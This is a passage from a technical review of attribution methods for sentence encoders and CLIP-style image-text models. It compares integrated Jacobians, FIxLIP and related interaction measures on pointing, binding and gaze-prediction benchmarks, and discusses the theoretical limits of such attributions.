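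Another option is to train a model on a task whose correct matrix is known, as Eberle and colleagues did with digit sequences and Vasileiou and Eberle did with shared nouns. A similar test for image-text encoders could pair simple synthetic pictures with captions, with the correspondence between them built in. The grid of photographs is a partial substitute, because people know which photograph shows the pizza but not whether CLIP uses its crust, its round shape or the table beneath it.

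### Comparisons from 2026

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki and colleagues repeated the recognition test with CLIP ViT-B/16 and the larger MetaCLIP-2:

| Method | CLIP, 1 object | CLIP, 4 objects | MetaCLIP-2, 1 object | MetaCLIP-2, 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| attention map, divided among words | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

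Integrated Jacobians thus outperform FIxLIP with several objects in a second experiment too, and on MetaCLIP-2 they also do so with a single object. All three researchers had worked on FIxLIP, so they had no obvious reason to favor integrated Jacobians. The strong result for dividing an attention map among words deserves more caution, because they were proposing that method. It also takes far less computation than integrated Jacobians or FIxLIP, so it is worth testing on the curves as well.

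*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, another way to estimate the interactions that FIxLIP estimates with linear regression. ProxySHAP gave better curves than the regression on both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. It took about as long as the regression, or about ten times as long with an optional adjustment. Some of FIxLIP's earlier errors therefore came from estimating the coefficients rather than from limiting the explanation to pairs.

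Attributions can also be tested against human behavior. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* applies integrated Jacobians to CLIP to predict where people look as they hear a sentence. Such a prediction can succeed only if the attributions contain some information about which words go with which parts of a picture. But like the pointing game, this tests the model and the method together, so faithful attributions would fail if the model matched words to pictures differently from the way people do.

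## What the attributions have shown about trained models

Researchers have used attribution matrices to study which words sentence encoders compare, how well CLIP and similar models link words to objects, and when these links fail. Most of the findings come from the matrices alone, without a test of whether the model responds to changed inputs as the attributions predict. Findings that pass such a test have better support.

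### Which word pairs make up a sentence similarity

Möller and colleagues analyzed 1,000 STS pairs with S-MPNet and found that 38% of the entries at layer eleven were negative, so many positive and negative contributions partly cancel in a similarity score.

On average, the 5% of entries with the largest absolute values in a matrix summed to 77% of the score. For two sentences of 12 tokens each, that is about 7 of the 144 token pairs. However, the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. For some sentence pairs the top entries summed to far more than the score, and for others to less than zero.

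Part of this spread may come from dividing by the score. The benchmark includes pairs of unrelated sentences, whose similarity can be close to zero. If the score is 0.05 and the top entries sum to 0.15, their sum is 300% of the score, although it exceeds the score by only 0.10.

Getting the standard deviation below 5 points requires adding up 78% of the pairs, and getting it below 2 points requires 92%. These figures support the claim that a few large entries summarize a matrix poorly. Möller and colleagues go further and conclude that sentence encoders need to attend to most tokens to make accurate predictions. But they didn't remove any words, so the figures don't measure how much the score would change without the smaller contributions.

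Nouns and verbs are prominent among the highest-ranked word pairs, which broadly agrees with Vasileiou and Eberle's BiLRP results for Sentence-BERT. However, nouns are common in these sentences, and both studies rely on attributions alone. A direct test would delete a noun from some sentences and a less prominent kind of word from others, then compare how far the similarity scores fall.

These patterns may not hold for other encoders. Möller and colleagues show examples in which two models produce different matrices for the same sentences, and note that this can happen even when the models' overall scores agree well.

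### Negation and opposite adjectives

The adjusted encoders had been fine-tuned further, so it was unclear whether the findings applied to the models people normally use. In 2024, Möller and colleagues studied unmodified encoders, examining which syntactic roles the models attend to and how they score adjectives with opposite meanings. They found that the encoders mostly ignore negation and have a lexical bias, which roughly means that individual word choices affect the similarity more than they should.

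This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier examples, in which an encoder matched "not" and "good" with "bad" and gave "poorly" a negative contribution. An encoder can handle a few such cases correctly and still miss most negations. The examples were also single sentence pairs, chosen to illustrate the method, and they came from an adjusted model.

Anyone can check the claim about negation without attributions by adding "not" to one of two matching sentences and seeing whether their similarity falls. If it doesn't, the attributions can help explain why. If the entries for "not" are close to zero, the encoder barely uses the word. If they are clearly negative but the score stays high, the matches between the other words outweigh them.

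### CLIP links words to objects without training on boxes

Even without training on boxes, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model reached an accuracy of 79.0% on COCO in the pointing game.

Moeller and colleagues ran the same test on MetaCLIP and on four models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. They then fine-tuned the models for five epochs on the training images and captions of COCO or Flickr30k. They used CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss and no boxes. The table shows pointing accuracy in percent before and after this tuning, with the OpenCLIP models listed by their training data:

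| Model | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 → 82.9 | 72.1 → 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION | 63.3 → 83.2 | 52.0 → 61.8 |
| OpenCLIP, CommonPool | 58.8 → 67.1 | 53.0 → 56.2 |
| OpenCLIP, DataComp | 56.0 → 75.1 | 48.9 → 56.0 |
| OpenCLIP, DFN | 54.3 → 74.6 | 43.3 → 58.3 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 → 77.1 | 46.4 → 57.2 |

The same paper elsewhere gives slightly higher Flickr30k results for the tuned LAION (63.6) and DataComp (60.0) models, but the pattern is the same. Every open model starts well behind OpenAI's and improves with tuning. The LAION model catches up on COCO but remains about 17 points behind on Flickr30k, perhaps because Flickr30k is smaller, so five epochs involve fewer training steps.

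Moeller and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP models generalize poorly beyond their original training data. In their view, the models must be explicitly trained on some kinds of objects before they reliably connect the word with the image.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* lists ImageNet accuracy, a standard measure of how well a model names the main object in a photograph, for two comparable models. A ViT-B/16 model trained on DataComp reaches 73.5%, compared with 68.6% for OpenAI's. If this is the same DataComp model as in the table, it is about 5 points better than OpenAI's at naming objects, although it is 23 points worse at pointing to them.

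Low pointing accuracy may therefore not mean that a model fails to recognize the object. Its class token may have gathered the relevant information before the second-to-last hidden layer, so attributions at that layer no longer credit the patches for it. Fine-tuning could change the layer at which this happens. Computing attributions at several layers, or covering the object and measuring how far the score falls in each model, could help distinguish between the explanations. The existing deletion tests can't do this because they cover OpenAI's model and the LAION model after tuning, but not the LAION model before tuning.

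### Sheep and snowboards

Results vary widely between kinds of objects, which overall averages hide. For the LAION model before tuning, Moeller and colleagues computed the average energy (the share of positive attribution inside the object's box) for each COCO class. It ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants also scored high, while cell phones and baseball bats were near the bottom.

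Object size probably explains part of this range. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the image has an energy equal to the box's share of the area. This would be 0.5 for a sheep that fills half the image. For a snowboard in a box of 3 × 3 patches, it would be 9/196, or about 0.05, so an energy of 0.07 would be barely better than an even spread. Snowboards and baseball bats also tend to appear with a person using them, and the person may be a more reliable clue to the word than the object itself.

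The changes after tuning are more informative, because each class keeps the same test images and boxes. Most classes improved, and the gains relative to the variation within each class were largest for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks. In one example, the original model failed to locate a clock, and in another it assigned a negative attribution between a surfboard and its name. The tuned model located both objects.

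The comparison changes the model but keeps the test images and captions the same. It shows that training on similar data alters the attributions for those inputs. It does not test whether the model also responds more strongly when someone removes the clock.

### Negative attributions to the wrong object

When a caption names two objects, the attribution between one object's name and the other object's region is often negative. Moeller and colleagues tested this on COCO examples with at least two classes of object that each appear exactly once in the image. The attribution between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. The researchers conclude that CLIP can "actively penalize mismatches".

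However, the cosine can produce negative entries even if neither encoder has learned anything about mismatches. Suppose that, before rescaling, a black image has the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0) and padding has the embedding (0, 1, 0, 0). In both encoders, a cat adds 2 to the third coordinate and a dog adds 2 to the fourth. For a photograph and a caption with both animals, the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. Integrated Jacobians divide it as follows:

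| | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| cat region | 1.00 | −0.55 |
| dog region | −0.55 | 1.00 |

The rescaling makes the two animals compete, so the entries for the mismatched pairs are negative. Without it, these entries would be zero, because the two animals use separate coordinates.

These entries do describe how the score behaves. In this example, adding a dog to a photograph of a cat lowers the cosine from 0.80 to 0.60 if the caption mentions only the cat. Any other unmentioned object that added 2 to a coordinate of its own would lower it by the same amount, so the drop doesn't mean that the model has recognized a dog as a poor match for "cat".

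Moeller and colleagues did not check the negative attributions by removing or replacing the other object. One test would be to add different unmentioned objects to the same photograph and see whether those with the most negative attributions lower the score the most. They also stress that the effect is inconsistent. In about a third of their cases, the attribution to the other object was not negative, and they often saw positive attributions in scenes such as kitchens, bathrooms and tennis courts.

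### Captions that name the wrong object

Moeller and colleagues did change the input when they replaced an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one. Such captions are called hard negatives. The researchers generated some automatically with the procedure behind Hard Negative Captions (HNC), a dataset built from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image and the relations between them. The automatic captions follow a simple subject-predicate-object template.

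The attribution fell in 95.2% of the COCO pairs and 74.1% of the HNC pairs. Given how often the similarity score also fell, the two must have fallen together in at least 90% of the COCO pairs and 63% of the HNC pairs. This is the study's best evidence that the attributions reflect how CLIP processes particular words.

The percentages reflect only the direction of the change, so a fall from 0.020 to 0.019 counts as much as a fall to −0.010. A wrong word may also fit the rest of the scene less well, so its attributions could fall everywhere and not just in the box. Comparing the change inside the box with the change outside it would show whether the attributions locate the mistake.

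The weaker result on HNC may be partly due to its short template captions. Even with correct captions, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had a pointing accuracy of 65.0% on HNC, compared with 79.0% on COCO. The LAION model before tuning had 51.6% on HNC and 63.3% on COCO.

### Where CLIP's attributions miss the object

To find out what the worst cases have in common, Moeller and colleagues collected COCO objects with an energy below 0.2. This gave about 200 examples for each of three models (OpenAI, LAION and DFN), which they sorted by hand into five types:

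- scenes in which certain objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices
- attributions that extend slightly beyond the box
- objects that are covered or only partly visible
- actual misidentifications
- difficult or unusual scenes

Scenes with objects that usually appear together account for about half the failures in all three models. Contrastive training may offer little reason to separate such objects. If nearly every photograph with "tennis racket" in its caption also shows a court, the court is almost as useful as the racket for picking the right caption. Moeller and colleagues suggest adding training examples, possibly synthetic ones, that break these associations.

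The attributions alone don't show whether CLIP uses the court. By the second-to-last layer, attention may have moved information about the racket into patches that show the court. One test would be to erase the racket from the photograph and leave the court. If the score for a caption about a racket barely changed, the model would be relying on the court, and the attribution would be correct. If the score fell sharply, the attribution would have assigned the racket's contribution to the wrong patches. Better training data would fix the model's reliance on the court, but not an error in the attribution.

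The selection rule also affects the proportions. Small objects are more likely to have an energy below 0.2, because even a little attribution outside the box is a large share of the total. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that attributions extending only slightly beyond the box are a minor disagreement with the people who drew it.

### Comparing CLIP with SigLIP and SigLIP-2

Baniecki and colleagues used FIxLIP to compare CLIP with Google's SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP-2. The table shows the scores on their recognition test with grids of four photographs, where higher is better:

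| Size | Model | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | SigLIP-2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

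The table includes SigLIP-2 and CLIP at two sizes, and SigLIP-2 scores higher at both. In the larger ViT-L/16 version, SigLIP-2 has no clear advantage over SigLIP. The researchers also observe that smaller models generally score higher, which is true of SigLIP-2 but not of SigLIP.

According to the FIxLIP paper, the method can explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than CLIP. This doesn't necessarily mean that SigLIP-2 matches words with objects more accurately. A model could score lower because it confuses the objects, or because pairs of features don't capture its behavior well.

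The CLIP and SigLIP models may also have been tested on different objects. For the SigLIP models, Baniecki and colleagues left out texts that name the goldfish or the iPod, because the tokenizer splits these names into several tokens. When a text names all four objects, only three of the ten combinations of photographs remain. If the CLIP results include all ten, the choice of objects may explain some of the difference.

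FIxLIP estimates its entries from the similarity scores of masked inputs, so these results involve changing the input. But a high evaluation score means only that the signs of the entries match what people see in the grid. A separate test could be to replace one photograph, such as the pizza, and check whether the similarity score falls by about as much as the entries predict.

### A doll and a dollar

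Individual matrices can reveal errors that an average would hide. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction in the explanation links the text token "doll" with an image patch that shows the word "dollar". They remark that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons. Like the photograph of the "town" sign, the example suggests that the model matches words in the caption with similar letters in the image.

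FIxLIP relies on masking, so it provides some direct evidence for this match. On average over the masks, showing the patch raised the score more when "doll" was also visible. However, the patch may contain more than letters, and masking hides all of it at once. Replacing "dollar" in the photograph with an unrelated word would be a better test. A single example also doesn't show how often the model makes this kind of match.

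Another of their examples, a photograph of an elephant and a white bird, shows why it helps to separate main effects from interactions. Both "white" and "bird" have positive interactions with the patch containing the bird, so the model links the words to the right place. Yet the main effect of "bird" is negative, and the researchers note that deleting the word from the caption might even raise the score, which is easy to test.

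### Predicting where people look

Psycholinguists often study how people understand speech by tracking their eye movements as they listen to a sentence and look at a scene. In an experiment by Altmann and Kamide (1999), the scene showed a boy, a cake and several inedible objects, such as a toy train and a ball. When people heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before the speaker mentioned it. After "The boy will move", they looked at the objects that are easy to move.

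*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* tests whether attributions from CLIP follow the same pattern. It uses all 18 scenes from the original experiment, each paired with two sentences that end by naming the same target object, such as the cake. The verb in one sentence fits only the target, while the verb in the other fits all four objects the subject could act on.

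The researchers computed a matrix of integrated Jacobians for each complete sentence and its scene. To get a heat map for any point in the sentence, they added up the columns of the words up to that point. They set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Their measure, target preference, is the target's share of the attribution minus the average share of the other objects. The table shows how much higher target preference was with the restrictive verb, along with each model's ImageNet accuracy:

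| Model | ImageNet accuracy | before the noun | at the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 68.6% | 0.262 | −0.007 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 73.5% | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 79.2% | 0.263 | 0.115 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DFN | 81.4% | 0.318 | −0.034 |

All four models have a significant advantage for the restrictive verb before the noun (p between 0.002 and 0.011), but none has a significant advantage at the noun. The decline between the two points is significant for only one model individually (p = 0.014), but it is significant in a joint analysis of all four (p = 0.005). In a comparison that used only CLIP's text encoder and labels for the objects, the effect was in the same direction but weaker and not significant (p = 0.081).

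The researchers find the result notable because CLIP learned to match whole captions with images rather than to predict the next word. If its attributions still favor the cake after "eat", associations between words and images may be enough to produce this pattern.

The experiment changes the input by swapping one verb for another, but the outcome is still an attribution. One could check the result without relying on the attribution method by cropping each object out of the scene and comparing its similarity scores with "The boy will eat the" and "The boy will move the".

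Such a check would also avoid a problem with using the complete sentence. In CLIP's text encoder, each token draws information only from earlier ones, so the hidden vector for "eat" contains nothing about "cake". The researchers rely on this to rule out information from later words. But an attribution also depends on how the hidden vector affects the final embedding, which the whole sentence influences through the closing marker and the rescaling to length 1. The attribution for "eat" can therefore depend on "cake". Both sentences in a pair end with the same noun, which limits the problem, but the noun could still interact differently with the two verbs. Running the method on the sentence only up to "the" would remove the problem.

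The result also depends on how the attributions are processed. Without normalization, none of the four models has a significant effect before the noun, and three of the four estimates are in the wrong direction. Shifting the values so that the lowest becomes zero gives a significant effect in three models, and a softmax, which turns the values into positive shares, does so in two. Setting negative values to zero works best, so the researchers chose it for the main analysis. They conclude that negative attributions are unreliable or at least uninformative for this task. That is hard to reconcile with the view that negative entries in CLIP mark mismatched objects, since information about mismatches should help separate the cake from the train.

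They also excluded a fifth model, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN, because its attributions to the target were already negative at the verb. They suspect a problem with the model or the software. Even so, the method needs testing on more models of this kind, since it failed on one of the five.

The sample is also small because the joint analysis combines four models tested on the same 18 scenes. The analysis lets the overall target preference vary by scene, but not the size of the verb's effect. If a few scenes produce the effect in every model, the p-values for that effect are probably too low. The best model failed to anticipate the target in two scenes in particular. In "The woman will bathe the baby", it favored the woman, which is reasonable because "The woman will bathe" usually means she will bathe herself. In "The chef will slice the fish", it did not find the fish even when the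 sentence named it.

A preference for the cake after "eat" may come from a simple association between the verb and the object, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The researchers note that the original experiment with people has the same limitation. To separate association from prediction, they suggest scenes with two edible objects, only one of which is strongly associated with "eat", or sentences that keep the verb but change who performs the action.

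## What a table of pairwise contributions cannot show

A patch-token matrix pairs image patches with caption tokens, so it has no cell for two words of the same caption. It therefore cannot show whether CLIP combines "boy" with "eat" or responds to each word separately. This matters most for captions with several objects, where the same words can combine in more than one way.

### Different encoders, same matrix

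Integrated Jacobians give the same matrix to the earlier image encoder that multiplies its two patches and to the one that averages them, although removing a patch lowers the score from 2 to 0 in the first and only to 1 in the second. The same can happen with words. Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and the caption is "red cube and blue sphere". The text embedding has two coordinates. The cube's region adds 1 to the first coordinate of the image embedding, and the sphere's region adds 1 to the second. Three text encoders compute the first coordinate from "red" and "cube" in different ways, and the second from "blue" and "sphere" in the same way:

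- The adding encoder gives ½ for each of the two words, wherever it appears.
- The co-occurrence encoder multiplies the values of the two words, so it gives 1 if both appear anywhere.
- The binding encoder also multiplies them, but only if the color comes directly before the noun.

All three give the caption a score of 2 and the same attribution matrix. "Red" and "cube" each get ½ with the cube's region, and "blue" and "sphere" each get ½ with the sphere's. The encoders differ once someone swaps the colors:

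| Text encoder | "red cube and blue sphere" | "blue cube and red sphere" | FIxLIP interaction of "red" and "cube" (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| adding | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| co-occurrence | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| binding | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

FIxLIP separates the adding encoder from the other two because it also estimates interactions within the caption. But neither FIxLIP nor any other method that only masks this caption can separate the co-occurrence encoder from the binding encoder, even if it includes interactions of every order. Masking hides words without rearranging them, and these two encoders return the same score for every masked version. Scoring the swapped caption separates them and requires one more pass through the text encoder.

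### Interactions of two words and a patch

An interaction between "red" and "cube" doesn't show which image region the two words match together, because that requires a value for a group of three features, the two words and an image patch. An image with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens have about 1.9 million groups of three, of which 85,260 combine one patch with two tokens. Baniecki and colleagues stop at pairs and leave estimating larger groups efficiently to future work.

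For a dual encoder, the groups of one patch and two tokens are easier than their number suggests. If the image and text masks are independent, the Banzhaf interaction of patch i with tokens j and k is again a dot product:

$$e_{ijk}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(S_a\cup\{i\})-g(S_a)\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[h(S_b\cup\{j,k\})-h(S_b\cup\{j\})-h(S_b\cup\{k\})+h(S_b)\big]$$

The first factor is the contribution vector implied by FIxLIP's patch-token interactions. The second requires only masked texts and gives one vector for each of the 435 token pairs. In the example, this vector is zero for the adding encoder. For the other two encoders, the vector for "red" and "cube" is (1, 0), so the pair has an interaction of 1 with the cube's region and 0 with the sphere's.

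### How well CLIP binds attributes to objects

Linking "red" to the cube and "blue" to the sphere is called attribute binding. A bag-of-words model treats a caption as an unordered collection of words, as the adding and co-occurrence encoders do. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) argues that CLIP-style models often behave this way. In its benchmark, ARO, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the same words rearranged.

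Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed the result with computer-generated scenes of two objects. On three datasets, CLIP preferred the correct caption to the swapped one 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then looked for the missing information in each embedding separately. For each object, they trained a linear classifier to predict its attribute, such as its color, from the embedding of the whole image or caption. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 95% to 99% for images and 99% to 100% for texts. The text result is weaker evidence than it looks, because classifiers still reached 85% on text embeddings from control encoders trained only to recognize which attributes were present. On the control image embeddings, they reached only 66%.

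Their second experiment is more convincing. They kept both encoders fixed and trained a single matrix M that multiplies the text embedding before the dot product, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on one dataset rose from 58% to 95%. The gains were smaller on real photographs. After training on COCO, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% on the swapped captions of the SugarCrepe benchmark, and from 63% to 69% on the attribute part of ARO.

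So CLIP's embeddings contain information about binding that has little effect on the similarity score. An attribution matrix divides up the score, so it cannot show information that doesn't affect the score. *Readout Blindness* (2026) argues that the same is true of spatial relations, which the encoders retain but the scores don't reflect. One can still use the contribution vectors to see which patches and words the correction affects. With the extra matrix M, the score becomes g(a)·Mh(b) and its attributions become p_i·(Mq_j), which can be computed from the stored vectors.

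Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABE-CLIP*, compared several models on captions with swapped attributes. The table shows how often each preferred the correct caption, in percent:

| Model | ARO, attributes | SugarCrepe, attributes | ABC-6K, colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.9 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| CLIP with a trained matrix M | 68.5 | 74.6 | 68.9 |
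| NegCLIP, fine-tuned on swapped captions | 70.8 | 75.2 | 73.5 |
| FG-CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on regions and phrases | 64.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| ABE with CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| ABE with FG-CLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 85.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' own method, ABE, adjusts the word vectors, compares each with its five best-matching patches, and combines the result with the ordinary score. It helps FG-CLIP far more than CLIP, presumably because CLIP never learned to match individual patches with words. The best results may be slightly optimistic, since Zhang and colleagues chose how to weight the two scores on the same benchmarks. ABE also needs more than the single dot product of two embeddings that makes a dual encoder fast.

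Work from 2026 supports this. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that models trained with SigLIP's loss consistently beat those trained with CLIP's, but both still often chose captions with swapped colors. *CompoSET* (2026) tested 22 encoders on 80 scenes, comparing swapped attributes with attributes changed to a new value. The models partly detected the new values, but their ability to bind attributes collapsed. The scene explained 53% of the variation in the margins between captions, while the choice of model explained only 10%, so changing models is of limited help. However, *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports a training method that improves binding without swapped captions.

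The likely cause is the training task. The model learns to pick out an image's caption from the others in a batch, and these almost never contain the same words in a different arrangement, so recognizing the right words is enough. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which the reward for binding nearly vanishes at the scale of web data.

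When a CLIP matrix links both "red" and "cube" to the cube, the bag-of-words explanation should be the default until the model passes a test with swapped colors.

### Many matrices with the same total

Adding 0.1 to one cell and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged, so completeness has to be combined with other requirements. Three common ones are:

- linearity: the attributions for the sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions
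- symmetry: features that play the same role get the same values
- dummy: a feature whose effect never depends on the others has no interactions

Baniecki and colleagues point out that weighted Banzhaf interactions meet all three requirements. These interactions meet them for every p between 0 and 1, and the choice of p can matter a lot. In the binding encoder, "red", "cube" and the cube's region together add 1 to the score, but only when all of them are visible. The interaction of "red" with the region then equals p, the probability that "cube" is visible too, so the requirements allow it to take any value between 0 and 1.

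Also requiring completeness rules out the Banzhaf values but does not determine a single value for this pair. Faithful Shapley interactions give it ½, and Shapley-Taylor interactions give it ⅓.

Gradient-based methods have the same problem. For an image encoder that returns the smaller of two features, integrated Jacobians and Shapley values disagree as they do in the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), and both results add up to the score.

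The best reply is that these numbers measure different things. Integrated Jacobians describe how the score changes as the whole picture gradually appears, while Shapley values describe how it changes as the parts appear one by one in random order. A user who knows which of these matters has a reason to prefer one matrix.

If each encoder simply adds up separate contributions from its features, integrated Jacobians, Shapley values and Banzhaf interactions all give the same patch-token matrix, provided they use the same references and layer. A large disagreement between them therefore suggests that features of the same input interact. Agreement doesn't rule out such interactions, since all three methods with p = 0.5 give equal shares to the patches of the multiplying encoder.

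### Predicting what a change would do

People often read an attribution as a prediction. If a patch has a large positive value, they expect the score to rise when that patch becomes more prominent. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail completely, under three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear, where linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify.
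2. The user asks about a small range of values around the input, and the reference gives the feature values outside this range.
3. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large neural networks can do this.

Suppose the user wants to tell apart two behaviors, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. The user may apply any rule to the attributions. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first behavior, and the sensitivity its lowest among all models with the second. Then

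$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip, which ignores the attributions, already reaches 1.

A positive attribution doesn't imply that more of the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the output ignores the feature. For example, F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness must give x an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 1, F has a slope of 1 and G has a slope of −1, so a small increase in x raises F and lowers G. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can construct such a model for any local behavior and any attribution value.

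This result concerns the worst case, which training may rarely produce. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that for a very simple family of random polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the three image datasets, plain gradients did no better. The image experiments changed single pixels, though, so they are weak evidence about whole patches.

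The theorems do not rule out every use of attributions. The inference works for linear models, and the ordinary gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Removing a feature entirely is a different question from changing it slightly. Completeness gives the exact effect of removal when there is only one feature, but with several features the attributions can be wrong, as the multiplying and averaging encoders show.

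Bilodeau and colleagues study methods that give each feature one number, but their argument also applies to pairs, at least for scores without the cosine's rescaling. Let x be an image feature that is 0 in the reference and 1 in the photograph, and add c·x(1 − x) to one coordinate of the image embedding. The added term is zero at both ends, so its derivative integrates to zero along the path, and the integrated-Jacobian matrix stays the same for every caption. FIxLIP's coefficients don't change either, because masking only sets x to 0 or 1. But the slope of that coordinate in x at the photograph changes by −c, and c can be any number. So we can't tell from either matrix whether a small change in the image would raise or lower the score.

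People usually want to know what would happen if another word replaced the one in the caption. Integrated Jacobians evaluate the text encoder between padding and "dog", which provides no information about its response to "cat".

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that needs only a simple function and one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributing to groups of features can succeed where attributing to single features fails. This suggests treating an object's patches as one unit, especially since neighboring patches tend to be redundant.

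Moeller and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They cite the theorems, warn against conclusions about what would happen if an individual feature changed, and do not claim their attributions are guaranteed to be faithful. They defend the attributions with empirical evidence that the attribution usually fell when they put a wrong object in a caption. This supports using a matrix to decide what to test.

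Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly once the question is precise. This can take many evaluations. They estimate that about 20,000 would detect over 90% of models whose output is sensitive to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms. Questions about captions take much less computation to answer for a dual encoder, because the image embedding stays the same and each new caption takes one pass through the text encoder.

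### Why one caption beats another

A search engine ranks results, and a classifier built on CLIP picks the label with the highest score. Both depend on differences between scores, and a common amount added to all of them has no effect. For a photograph a and two captions b and b′, the difference is

$$s(a,b)-s(a,b')=g(a)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(b')\big)$$

with both embeddings rescaled to length 1. Subtracting the heat map for b′ from the one for b gives patch i's contribution to this difference, p_i·(h(b) − h(b′)), just as it did for a caption with and without one word. Subtracting the row sums of the two attribution matrices gives the same number. Computing it directly takes one run of integrated gradients with h(b) − h(b′) in place of a caption's embedding.

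Here is an example with invented numbers. A photograph of a dog on a lawn scores 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 with "a photo of a cat", and a black image scores 0.18 with both:

| Region | "dog" caption | "cat" caption | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog's head | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| dog's body | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| lawn | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| sum | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The body and the lawn both contribute to the score for "dog", but the head accounts for most of the lead over "cat". The differences add up to the full lead here because the black image scores the same with both captions. Otherwise they would add up to the lead minus the black image's own lead for "dog" over "cat".

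The differences also determine the relative probabilities of the classes. With CLIP's scaling factor at 100, the lead of 0.05 makes "dog" about 150 times as probable as "cat". The head contributes a factor of about 55 and the body a factor of about 2.7.

In the table, the map for "cat" is positive on the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, call a map that highlights an object the text does not name a hallucination, and trace it to the similarity of text embeddings. They computed the cosine for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names. It was never zero and averaged 0.59. If a method's heat map V depends linearly on the text embedding, and the embeddings of A and B have length 1 and form an angle θ, then

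$$V_B=\cos\theta\;V_A+V_{B\perp A}$$

where the last term is the map for the part of B's embedding that is perpendicular to A's. At a cosine of 0.59, the map for "cat" includes 59% of the map for "dog", plus this remainder.

"Hallucination" is a misleading word if the map correctly divides the score. A dog does raise the score for "cat", because cats and dogs have much in common. The map correctly explains the absolute score, but the user probably wanted to know about the choice between cat and dog.

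Bilgiç and colleagues' remedy is to remove the components that the text embedding shares with a set of distracting concepts, then make a map from what is left. This can show more clearly what is specific to "cat", but it explains the score for an altered query. The subtracted map explains the lead that determines the model's choice, but it depends on the alternative. For "dog", it may highlight the head when the alternative is "cat" and the whole animal when the alternative is "truck". Exact subtraction also does not work with methods such as Grad-ECLIP, which set negative values to zero.

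When a search engine ranks two images a and a′ for one query, the difference between their scores can be split among the query's words. Word j contributes q_j·(g(a) − g(a′)) to the difference, which shows which words favor which image. Patch maps can't be subtracted this way because a patch in one image has no counterpart in the other.

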